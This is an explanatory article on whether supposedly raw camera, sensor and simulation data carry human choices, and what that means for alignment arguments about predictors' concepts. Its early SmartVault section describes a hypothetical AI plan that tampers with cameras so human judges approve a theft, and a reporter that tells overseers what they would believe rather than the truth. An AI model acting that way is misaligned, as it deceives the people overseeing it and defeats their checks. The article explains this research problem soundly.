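# Human choices in supposedly raw sensor, video and simulation data

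## What is the claim about raw data, and why does it matter?

In machine learning, raw data are recordings that reach a model without human labels or interpretation, such as hours of camera footage or readings from a pressure gauge. Several arguments in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, begin with a machine that learns about the world only by predicting such data. Because nobody tells the machine what a chair or a theft is, it may come to represent the world through concepts that no human shares, and people may then be unable to find out what it has learned. A simple objection to these arguments is that such data are never raw. People designed the camera, decided where to point it and chose which footage to keep, and they also wrote the simulators that produce simulated data.

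### Learning by prediction

A predictor is a model that its developers train only to predict observations. An observation is whatever a sensor or simulator records and passes to the model, as opposed to the state of the world that caused it. For example, the data might include a video of a ball rolling off a table. The training program gives the model the first second of the video and has it predict the next frame. The program then compares the prediction with the frame the camera recorded and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It does the same for millions of other clips. No person has to label the ball or the table, because the later part of each recording serves as the answer to the earlier part. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, which means training on unlabelled data by predicting or matching parts of the data themselves.

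The method rests on the hope that predicting well requires some understanding of what is going on. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, worked on predicting video for at least ten years before the same idea succeeded with text. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he recalls expecting that a system able to predict a video would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Video turned out to be much harder than text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames. LeCun proposes having the model predict a representation of what comes next that leaves out details nobody could predict. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a model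 encodes an input. Training determines what the representation keeps, rather than a list of concepts written by people.

### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, built a detailed thought experiment around a predictor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room, such as locks and motors). The actuators are too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI system does it.

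The system's predictor takes in the camera observations so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs the video the camera would record if the vault did so. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate those judgements, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted video people would approve of. People only need to look at the predicted result, without having to follow the plan itself.

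That arrangement fails when a plan produces a good-looking video but a bad outcome. The plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The human judges would approve either plan. Yet the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without accounting for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The authors call the task of extracting such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". They considered adding more cameras but were not satisfied with relying on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat those too.

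They want a *reporter* instead, an extra output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers could train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can be confident about what happened. It is not known whether a reporter that answers correctly in those cases would also answer honestly about a plan that no human can follow.

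### One diamond, two ontologies

An ontology is the set of basic things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. To reason about ontologies precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human and the predictor each use a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts that could take different values and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Given some observations, one can calculate the probability of each value of every other node. The researchers expect real models to be far messier, but they look for the worst case in which a training strategy could fail, however unlikely.

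In their example, the human net has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a node for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. To set the human node from the predictor's net, one searches the positions for the diamond and chooses the human value that covers its coordinates.

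This is an example of ontology mismatch, where a model's basic concepts do not correspond simply to human ones. It is a mild example because, although no single node in the predictor matches the human's node, a short rule still connects the two nets. The report also gives more severe examples. Humans might think in terms of rigid bodies while an AI thinks in terms of atoms, which the authors find useful for building examples but do not think very likely. An AI might also forecast society using principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes. The authors worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the model's working parts as abstractions at all. They give the example of large language models, where researchers can make out some of the internal structure but much of it remains obscure.

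A reporter could learn to answer questions in either of two ways.

- A **direct translator** converts the values of the predictor's nodes into values of the human's nodes, by rules like the one for the diamond. It answers that the diamond is gone whenever the predictor's own computation has the diamond gone, however reassuring the video.
- A **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them. It answers that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person that it is.

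People judge the easy training cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers on them and the training error cannot distinguish the two. A preference for simpler reporters may not favour the direct translator either. The translator needs only rules of conversion, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the translator grows as the two ontologies move apart and the simulator's size does not depend on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that must say how many people are in a room, working from a predictor that represents the room as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each layer may make the conversion more complicated, and at some point simulating a human becomes simpler than translating.

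So it matters a good deal where a predictor's concepts come from. If they tend to be close to human concepts, the rules for converting between the two stay short, and ordinary training could plausibly produce an honest reporter. If they can be arbitrarily far from human concepts, the SmartVault's owners can't count on ordinary training to produce one.

### A reason to expect shared concepts anyway

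The natural abstraction hypothesis offers an argument for closeness that does not depend on who made the data. The hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads many different learners, including humans, to the same high-level concepts. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, stated it in three parts in an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*: the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many kinds of mind will converge; these are mostly the ones humans use; and they consist mainly of information that stays relevant at a distance, because most of what happens in any small region has no traceable effect far away. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but about six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and someone who wants to pick it up can ignore nearly everything else. Wentworth also points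 to babies, who learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, far too few to pick out the right category unless they already have some sense of which categories are worth naming. At the time of the interview, he had theorems about which information survives over long distances, but they did not yet address which minds would converge.

### The objection

The objection to raw data also concludes that a predictor's concepts may be close to ours, but for a different reason. People chose the sensors, viewpoints, recordings and simulator variables, so the predictor was never cut off from human concepts. The SmartVault has a camera on the diamond because its owners care about the diamond. If they had cared about air currents, they would have installed other instruments, and the predictor would have learned from other data. Human choices are even more obvious in a simulator. If a programmer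 writes a world of solid bodies with positions and velocities, a predictor of that world learns from a world that a person has already divided into objects.

The claim is that human choices determine much of what the data contain, and that something of the human ontology passes into the predictor through those choices. A reader can accept the first part and doubt the second, since a person may aim a camera for human reasons and still record only patterns of light.

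The objection and the natural abstraction hypothesis also make different predictions. If Wentworth is right, the origin of a recording should matter little as long as it carries enough information about the world, because a bottle holds together and moves as one piece whether or not anyone meant to film it. If human choices explain the concepts learned from the data, those concepts should become stranger as fewer human choices shape it.

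### Three senses of "human-shaped"

Human-shaped data are data whose content or format depends on people's choices about what to record, how to record it, and what to keep. The term can mean at least three things, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

The first is *choice*. People decided what to record. A biologist who sets a camera beside a waterhole has judged that the animals there are worth recording and that the gravel a mile away is not. The second is *content*. People, or things people made, appear in the recording. Modelling human concepts lowers a predictor's training error because people act on those concepts. For example, a model predicting footage of a shop will do better if it internally tracks which goods the shopkeeper considers valuable enough to lock away. The third is *format*. Engineers tuned the recording to human senses, as they do when they build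 a colour camera to produce pictures that look right to human eyes.

The three can come apart, as a few imagined recordings show.

| Recording | Choice: did people decide what to record? | Content: are people or their artefacts in it? | Format: is it tuned to human senses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone video of a family kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour video of an untouched forest | Yes | No | Yes |
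| Satellite heat readings of a city | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radio-telescope readings of a distant galaxy | Yes | No | No |

### Who wants to train this way

The question has become more practical as prominent researchers turn away from human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that models are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that future agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with an environment. Both specialize in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. They acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

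David Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence by reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Richard Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In a July 2026 talk, reported in Chinese by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, Sutton classed even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as contents of one particular world, and said an agent should discover them for itself from actions, observations and rewards.

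LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds models that learn from cameras and other sensors because, it says, real intelligence starts in the world and not in language. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs also works on models of space and physical behaviour, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

Few of these systems would strictly be predictors, because a reinforcement learner is also trained to maximize a reward. And not all of their designers think that experience excludes people. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though much of that experience is of humans. The reward signals they suggest include distance and energy consumption, but also profit, exam results and likes.

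## What does a camera settle before there is a picture?

A company such as AMI Labs, which wants its models to learn from the world, relies largely on cameras. The sensor, its position and its processing determine the observation function, which maps the state of the world to the recorded data the model receives. Whoever installs a camera chooses its position, but engineers settle most of the rest before the camera leaves the factory, for reasons of human vision, physics or cost. The reason matters because every camera builder has to work within the limits of physics, but only those with human customers need to suit human eyes.

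### From light to numbers

Light first passes through the lens, which focuses sharply at one distance and blurs objects much nearer or farther away. A small lens also collects less light. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, estimate that a phone's lens opening collects about a hundredth of the light that a large camera's does. Less light means more random noise, which hides faint detail. These limits are physical, but the demand for thin, cheap phones makes them tighter. The lens also bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which can leave thin green and magenta fringes towards the edges of the picture.

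Silicon sensors respond to some infrared and ultraviolet light as well as to visible light. To match human vision, manufacturers put a filter in front of the sensor that blocks the light people cannot see. Without it, infrared would distort the colours in the photograph.

The sensor is a grid of cells that turn light of any colour into electric charge. To record colour, manufacturers cover each cell with a red, green or blue filter, usually in the pattern that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. Each block of four cells has two green filters, one red and one blue. In his patent, *Color imaging array*, Bayer explains that he matched the sampling to the acuity of human vision, which resolves green detail best and blue detail worst. One variant gives blue only one cell in eight. Bayer also wanted a simpler and sturdier camera than the video cameras of the time, which generally split the beam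 between several sensors. With his single-sensor design, a cell under a red filter does not record the green and blue light that falls on it.

Exposure determines how much light each sensor cell collects. A cell can hold only so much charge, so a long exposure turns the brightest parts of a scene uniformly white, but a short one loses the darkest parts in noise. Setting the exposure therefore means choosing which detail to lose, and on most phones software makes that choice from measurements of the scene's brightness.

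A converter then turns each charge into a whole number. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels (10 bits), and a larger camera between 4,096 and 16,384 (12 to 14 bits). Two shades that fall on the same level become identical. Finer steps use more energy. A 12-bit converter uses roughly twice as much as an 11-bit one, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017).

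The image that photographers call raw already lacks infrared light, two of the three colours in every cell, and whatever fell outside the exposure.

### From numbers to a picture

A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, turns these numbers into a photograph. It subtracts the small signal that the sensor produces even in darkness, fills in dead cells from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. Then it estimates the two missing colours at every cell from the cells around it. This step discards little, but two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates as a result. Some pipelines now use neural networks for this estimation. For example, *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) uses one network to remove noise and another to fill in colours, so some of the picture is estimated by models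 trained on earlier pictures.

Human vision guides most of the next steps. The chip estimates the colour of the lighting and divides it out, so that white paper looks white both in sunlight and under a lamp, much as it does to a person in the room. This removes the tint of the light itself. The chip then converts the colours to a standard based on how an average human observer matches them. Later adjustments are a matter of taste. Delbracio and colleagues describe groups of "golden eye" experts who tune the colours to give a brand its look, sometimes with separate adjustments for skin tones. Manufacturers may also sell the same camera with different settings in different regions. Pictures from cameras sold in Asia and South America are often slightly more vivid than those from cameras sold in Europe and North America.

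The tone curve reduces the sensor's thousands of brightness levels, usually to 256. It spaces them to follow perceived brightness, with fine steps in the shadows and coarse ones in the highlights, so small differences between bright tones disappear. Another reason for the curve is that a screen cannot show the full range of light in a sunny street.

The camera also stores colour at lower resolution than brightness, commonly with one pair of colour values for each block of four pixels. People notice little of this loss. In *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017) blurred the colour in photographs while keeping the brightness sharp, and the results were often hard to tell from the originals. Finally, the camera compresses the file. A still-image encoder simplifies fine patterns that viewers are unlikely to notice, and a video encoder also saves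 space by storing mainly what has changed since earlier frames. The cost of storage and transmission determines how much information is discarded, starting largely with what people are least likely to see.

### Which steps matter to a machine?

Much of this processing makes little difference to software that only has to recognise things. Buckler and colleagues simulated a camera whose processing steps they could switch on and off, and tested eight computer-vision programs on its output. Five were neural networks, which they retrained for each version of the camera. For all but one program, only the filling-in of colours and the tone curve had a significant effect. A 44-layer network that sorts small pictures into categories misclassified 6.3% of them with full processing and 7.2% with only those two steps. A program that reconstructs three-dimensional shape from photographs failed completely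 without the tone curve.

The tone curve's importance complicates the objection to raw data. Engineers use such a curve partly because it suits human eyes, but Buckler and colleagues trace its usefulness to the statistics of light. In natural scenes, dim values are common and very bright ones are rare, so a curve with fine steps in the shadows spreads the values more evenly over the available levels. A designer who knew nothing about human vision might well choose a similar curve. The colour adjustments seem more specific to human vision, and they barely affected the programs. But those programs performed tasks such as naming objects, for which exact colour seldom matters, while a model that predicts video has to reproduce whatever colours the camera delivers.

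### One second of video

Suppose a sensor has 1920 by 1080 cells, or about 2.07 million, and records each at 12 bits. One frame is then about 24.9 megabits, and at 30 frames a second, the sensor produces about 746 megabits a second. If the finished video streams at 8 megabits a second, the amounts at each stage are as follows.

| Stage | Bits per pixel | Megabits per frame | Megabits per second |
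|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor output, one colour per cell | 12 | 24.9 | 746 |
| Three colours per pixel, 8 bits each | 24 | 49.8 | 1,493 |
| Colour stored once per four pixels | 12 | 24.9 | 746 |
| Compressed stream | 0.13 | 0.27 | 8 |

Filling in the colours doubles the amount of data without adding new measurements, and lowering the colour resolution then halves it. The compressed stream keeps roughly one bit in 93. Far more than one part in 93 of the useful information survives, because neighbouring pixels are similar, successive frames are even more similar, and some of the sensor's output was noise. But the encoder still discards data according to what people can see. It can readily discard faint, fast-changing texture, even where that texture would have helped a predictor infer something about the wind or the surface of a wall.

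### The missing clock

Ordinary video has 24 or 30 frames a second, which is enough for people to see smooth motion, but other purposes call for other rates. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* filmed insects mostly at 500 frames a second, nearly 17 times the 30-frame rate, under infrared lamps assumed to be invisible to them.

A lower frame rate loses fast movements, and editing can remove the time scale altogether. Online collections mix ordinary footage with slow motion and time-lapse, all stored at standard playback rates. In *The Pulse of Motion*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually train video models on this mixture without specifying how much real time passes between frames. They built a tool that estimates the true frame rate from the movement alone, training it on clips whose timing they had verified. On real clips from sources not used in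 training, its average error was about 3.5 frames a second, compared with an average true rate of about 39.

Gao and colleagues then applied the tool to 16 video generators. Sora-2 saved its videos at 30 frames a second and Veo-3.1-Fast at 24, but the motion in both sets of videos fitted an average of about 36. Things in these videos therefore tended to happen too slowly. Viewers preferred versions that the researchers had sped up or slowed down to match the tool's estimates.

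People know roughly how fast someone falls onto a bed, and a recording that kept its timestamps would contain that information. Human conventions for filming and editing removed it, leaving the models with a vaguer sense of time than people have, and vaguer than unedited footage would have given them.

### Cameras for bees, robots and simulated creatures

Some researchers build cameras whose output does not follow human vision, which makes the usual choices easier to see. *Recording animal-view videos of the natural world using a novel camera system* (Vasas, Lowell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for filming colours as animals perceive them. It splits incoming light between two consumer cameras, one for visible light and one for ultraviolet. The researchers had to replace the ultraviolet camera's factory filter because it blocked ultraviolet light. The pair records four channels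 (ultraviolet, blue, green and red), and software converts them into the estimated responses of a particular animal's light receptors. In direct sunlight, the estimates accounted for 96% to 99% of the variation in responses calculated from a laboratory-style spectrometer.

One of their subjects is the black-eyed Susan, a flower whose petals look entirely yellow to people. The outer parts of the petals also reflect ultraviolet light and the inner parts do not, so a bee sees a two-tone pattern. Ordinary video of a meadow doesn't contain this pattern, so a predictor trained on it can't learn it. *Natural image statistics for mouse vision* reports similar surprises from ultraviolet and green photographs taken at about the height of a mouse's eye. Clouds, for example, often looked darker and fainter in ultraviolet. Both projects depart from human vision, but people still chose the bee and the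 mouse, and they also chose to leave artificial objects out of the mouse pictures.

Event cameras depart further, since they do not record frames at all. Each pixel watches the logarithm of the light falling on it, L, and reports an event when L has changed by a set threshold, C, since that pixel's last event:

L(now) − L(last event) = +C or −C

In an event camera, an idea borrowed from biological eyes, each pixel records an event when the logarithm of its brightness changes by a threshold the designers chose. Because the rule uses a logarithm, a doubling of the light counts the same in shade as in sunshine. An event consists of the pixel's position, the time, and whether the light rose or fell. Current sensors time events to about a microsecond, according to *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026). *Event-based Vision* (2019) gives their brightness range as 140 decibels, against 60 for conventional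 cameras. This means the brightest light they can measure is about ten million times as bright as the dimmest, compared with a thousand times for conventional cameras. However, event cameras do not record absolute brightness, and they record almost nothing when the light is steady and neither the camera nor the scene moves. A model trained to predict event data would therefore learn about moving edges.

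Two other projects use an algorithm to choose part of the design. In *Learning Sensor Multiplexing Design through Back-propagation*, Chakrabarti (2016) trained a colour mosaic together with the network that reconstructs pictures from it. Each cell in a repeating 8-by-8 block could have a red, green or blue filter, or none. Training favoured coloured cells at first, but gradually replaced most of them with unfiltered ones that collect all the visible light, leaving colour measurements scattered among them. The pictures were significantly more accurate than those from Bayer's pattern. However, accuracy was measured by closeness to a red-green-blue picture for human viewers, and the training photographs came from a camera with a Bayer mosaic.

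In *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence* (2025), Tiwary, Young and colleagues let eyes evolve in a video-game world, starting from a single light-sensing cell. The simulated creatures had to navigate, tell food from poison or track a target, and *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) notes that different tasks led to different visual systems. Both compound eyes like those of insects and eyes with lenses emerged, according to heise online's *AI Simulates Evolution*. People wrote the tasks, though they didn't program the simulation to copy a human eye. They also borrowed from cameras the parts that evolution could vary, including lenses, apertures and sensors, as MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* explains.

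### What networks learn about the camera

These choices matter because networks pick up traces of the camera, even when nobody wants them to. An early case came from self-supervised learning. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros showed a network two square patches from one photograph and had it guess which of eight neighbouring positions the second occupied relative to the first. They hoped the network would have to recognise objects to do this, since knowing what a cat looks like helps in placing the ear above the eye. To stop the network from solving the task by following lines across the border, they left a gap between the patches and shifted each at random by a few pixels.

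Colour fringes gave the network another shortcut. Some lenses make the green part of the image slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, so the direction of the fringe shows where on the lens a patch came from. A network that can locate both patches this way can do its task without recognising anything in them. To check, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position in the photograph. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting those images makes the network look more accurate than it is, so the effect of removing most of the difference between green and magenta is better evidence. That almost invisible change raised the error on the best tenth to 0.321.

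Even with the colour cue suppressed, the network's representation still grouped pictures of cats, people and birds without any labels. Mundhenk and colleagues, who call the fringes a way to "cheat", also blurred colour to hide them, which left most colour patterns intact.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces far more widely, in 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a representation for other programs to use. Some had been trained on images with category labels, some by self-supervised learning, and some by matching images with captions, as OpenAI's CLIP was. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained only a simple linear classifier on its representations. If the classifier can recover a camera setting, the representation must contain information about that setting.

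For compression, they saved images in six versions that differed in JPEG quality and colour resolution. Random guessing would identify the version about 17% of the time. With the better caption-trained encoders, the classifier identified it more than 80% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

Identifying the camera's manufacturer is harder to test fairly, because people photograph different things with different cameras. If birdwatchers prefer one brand, a classifier might identify it from the birds in the pictures. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test images, and covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin border from which the encoders could no longer recognise objects. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11.11% of the time. Accuracy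 was above 20% with every caption-trained encoder and above 30% with some. The self-supervised encoders also gave better accuracy than chance, but none exceeded 30%.

The camera also affects which pictures an encoder treats as similar. For each photograph, Ramos and colleagues found the ten closest others in the representation and measured what share came from the same kind of device, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for one version of CLIP and 59.0% for SigLIP, both trained on captions. It was 57.1% for ConvNeXt and 53.1% for ViT, which were trained on labels, and 58.3% for MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2, which were self-supervised. If the two kinds of device were equally common and made no difference, the share would be about 50%. Some of the excess may reflect what people like to photograph with their phones, because the pictures were uncovered in this test.

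A cleaner test used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed one object from the same angle, photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to pick out the other one in the pair from among others. Encoders did worse when the wrong answers came from the same kind of camera as the given photograph than when they came from the other kind. One fell from almost perfect to below 85%.

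Compression could mislead object recognition in the same way. Accuracy fell when only pictures of the wrong objects shared the test picture's JPEG setting, and it rose when only pictures of the right object did. The researchers made these conditions deliberately extreme. When they assigned the settings at random, which is closer to ordinary use, accuracy usually fell only slightly.

The self-supervised encoders were the least affected. Developers train such encoders on randomly recoloured and blurred copies of each picture, which teaches them to ignore exactly these differences. When Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-matching model with similar alterations, the traces of processing became much weaker. They do not claim that this is the whole cause, since SigLIP had no such training and still retains less about JPEG compression than some similar models. None of the 47 encoders predicts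 video, so the result may not hold for models that do. A model that has to predict every pixel of the next frame can do so more accurately if it represents the fringes and compression blocks, because they are part of the frame. One that predicts only a representation, as LeCun proposes, could learn to leave them out.

### Is a trace of the camera a human concept?

A defender of the raw-data thought experiments can accept all of this and still deny that it brings a model closer to people. A network that encodes a JPEG setting has learned about something people made, but hardly anyone classifies things by JPEG settings. Most people have never noticed a colour fringe, and many of the differences Ramos and colleagues studied are invisible to the eye. If such traces affect the model's ontology, they may add to the ontology mismatch by giving the model distinctions that its users lack. These distinctions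 are not very alien, since an optical engineer could explain them in a sentence, but they are also not the kind that the objection led us to expect.

The objection is stronger when applied to what the camera leaves out. Two petals that differ only in ultraviolet light produce nearly the same pixel values, so a predictor of ordinary video cannot learn to tell them apart by colour. Although a camera's colour filters do not respond to light exactly as the eye does, the camera limits the predictor to roughly the visual differences that people can see. This rules out some concepts that people would find hard to share, but it does not determine how the predictor organises what remains. The predictor that Christiano and colleagues imagined, with a node for every position in the room, could learn from the same pixels as a person who thinks simply of a diamond on a pedestal.

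## What do placement, framing and camera movement add?

A camera's design limits which visual differences reach a predictor, but it doesn't separate one thing in a scene from another. The person pointing the camera partly does. Someone photographing a dog usually puts the whole dog near the middle of the picture, the right way up, and steps back if the tail is missing. Someone filming the dog turns the camera to follow it and stops recording when it falls asleep. These choices help distinguish the dog from the lawn and fence behind it, even though neither person has labelled anything.

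### The photographer's habits

Psychologists call the angle from which people most readily recognise an object its canonical view. For many everyday objects, this view is from slightly above and shows the front and one side. People tend to choose similar angles when imagining an object and when photographing it. Eye-movement researchers use the term "photographer bias" for the habit of placing the subject in the middle of a picture, and consider it one reason viewers look there first.

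These habits carry over into training datasets. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out that these datasets come largely from sites like Flickr, where people post the photographs they want to share. People rarely share a picture of a chair lying on its back in a bathroom, for example, so objects in ImageNet tend to appear against typical backgrounds and from a few angles.

### Which way is up?

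One training method depends on photographers holding the camera level. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to identify the rotation. Nobody had to label the photographs, because the researchers knew how far they had turned each one. To tell that a dog is upside down, it helps to find its head and legs and know how they are usually arranged. The trained network responded strongly to parts such as eyes, noses, tails and heads.

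The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They kept the early layers of the rotation network fixed and used labels to train only the later ones. This network classified 91.2% of pictures correctly, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained entirely with labels and 72.5% when the fixed layers held random values.

Gidaris and colleagues note that the task of predicting an image's rotation is well defined because people tend to photograph objects upright, with pictures of round objects as the exception. If the photographs had come from a camera tumbling at random, every orientation would be equally common. A rotated photograph would then look as ordinary as the original, and no network could do better than one guess in four. What the network learned about heads and tails therefore depended on people holding their cameras level.

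This clue comes partly from gravity. Dogs stand on their feet whether or not anyone photographs them, so images from a robot that used a motion sensor to keep its camera level would provide the same clue. Somebody has to decide to keep the camera level, but a designer with no interest in dogs would probably make the same decision.

### One object per picture

Contrastive learning, a more successful family of methods, benefits from framing in another way. The training program takes two random crops of one photograph, alters their colours, and teaches the network to give them similar representations that are distinct from those of other photographs. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that this works best when each photograph shows a single object. Two crops of a cat may contain an ear and a paw, which the network learns to associate.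 But two crops of a living room may contain the sofa and the fridge, and the training then pushes the network to stop distinguishing sofas from fridges.

To test this, they trained the same contrastive method on three collections of roughly 118,000 pictures each. The first contained everyday scenes from the COCO collection, the second contained single objects cropped from COCO scenes along boxes that human annotators had drawn, and the third was a tenth of ImageNet. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representations and tested it on photographs from Pascal, another standard collection, both whole and cropped to one object. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100.

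| Training pictures | Whole Pascal photographs | Single objects cut from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut from COCO scenes | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

Training on scenes worked best for whole photographs, where it helps to know which objects and backgrounds go together, while training on cut-out objects worked best when only one object was visible. A network trained on cut-outs might do better on cut-outs just because they resemble its training images, so Purushwalkam and Gupta also tested on whole photographs that contained either a table or a chair but not both. Training on cut-outs still did slightly better, by 74.9 to 73.6.

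Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, doubt that the sofa-and-fridge problem arises often. With the usual settings, each crop covers at least a fifth of the picture and often far more, so two crops almost always overlap. When the researchers forced the crops to overlap less, the training task became harder, but the network's results on other tasks stayed about the same. Even patches that don't overlap share the photograph's lighting and camera viewpoint, which gives the network something useful to learn.

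They also compared ImageNet pictures, which average 1.7 objects, with COCO scenes, which average 7.3. When they fitted a simple classifier to fixed representations, training on each collection worked better for tests that resembled it. ImageNet training scored higher on identifying pet breeds (68.9% against 62.6%), and COCO training scored higher on whole Pascal photographs (80.9 against 75.8). When they instead fine-tuned the entire network for each new task, COCO training did as well as ImageNet training or slightly better.

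The test with fixed representations is more informative about the objection to raw data than the fine-tuning test, because fine-tuning uses human labels, which can supply distinctions that the original training did not. Van Gansbeke and colleagues also cite evidence that mainly the simpler visual features survive fine-tuning. With fixed representations, a simple classifier has to rely on distinctions that are already easy to read from the representation, and in that test the choice between single objects and scenes made a difference of several points. But people took the COCO photographs too, so the test compares two styles of human photography and does not show what a network would learn from pictures that nobody had framed.

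Video can be used to find objects without relying on a photographer's framing. Purushwalkam and Gupta took pairs of frames at least 40 frames apart and trained a network to match them. Matching whole frames raised the score on cut-out Pascal objects from 70.9 to only 72.2. They then used an algorithm to propose regions in each frame and track similar-looking ones through the clip, without any human labels. This raised the score to 75.9, compared with 76.2 for tracks drawn by human annotators. Automatic tracking therefore appears to work almost as well as human annotation for this purpose. However, the clips came from a collection made for testing tracking software, so each one already kept something trackable in view.

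### Chairs in the bathroom

A network that learns from people's favourite photographs may learn the photographers' habits along with the objects. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to find out how much this matters. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph things in their own homes. An app told each worker which of four kinds of room to use and which of three angles to photograph from. It also picked one of 50 rotations at random and displayed a box on the phone's screen to show how to turn the object. Many workers cheated by photographing a picture of the object on a screen. The researchers removed these and other faulty pictures, which left 50,000 of the 95,824 submitted.

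They tested six networks that other teams had trained on ImageNet between 2012 and 2018, using the 113 categories the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. In a pilot test, seven people identified the objects about 95% of the time.

For one of the networks, the researchers also compared the best and worst conditions within each category. The gap was about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for room and viewpoint. When they counted only the better conditions, accuracy returned to nearly its ImageNet level. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each category. With about 160 pictures per category, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of four rooms.

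Clutter explains some of the overall drop. In *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, Borji (2020) noticed that many of the photographs contain several objects, and drew a box around the right one. Testing the networks on only the boxed area recovered about 10 to 15 points of the loss. Some of the remaining pictures were very hard for people too, and a few had the wrong label. Borji agrees, though, that a large gap remained.

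Newer models have closed most of the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and 22 million captioned videos. It correctly identifies 88.2% of ObjectNet pictures in the 113 categories shared with ImageNet, and 79.0% when the test includes all 313 ObjectNet categories. On ImageNet it scores 85.4%, but with 1,000 categories to choose from, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, the gap is far smaller than it was in 2019. Part of the improvement came from altering the photographers' compositions during training. Heavy random cropping, mirror-image flips and changes of brightness and colour added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

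The older networks' difficulties count against a simple version of the objection. People had framed nearly every picture those networks learned from, and those choices left the networks with a narrower, less human concept of a chair, which depended on the room and the angle in a way that ours mostly doesn't. A much larger and more varied collection seems to have fixed most of this, although the newer model also learned from captions what people call things, which a model that predicts video would not learn from the images alone.

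ObjectNet barely tests the effect of centring, because its objects are mostly in the middle of the picture with little in front of them. All are household objects that a person can safely pick up and turn.

### Forwards or backwards?

People who film also have habits in how they move the camera. *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (Wei, Lim and colleagues, 2018) tested how readily a network learns these habits. The researchers trained the network to judge whether a clip was running forwards or backwards. Its input was optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each point moves between frames, rather than the pictures themselves. The researchers gave it every clip in both directions, so guessing would be right half the time. They hoped it would learn facts about the world, such as that water flows downwards.

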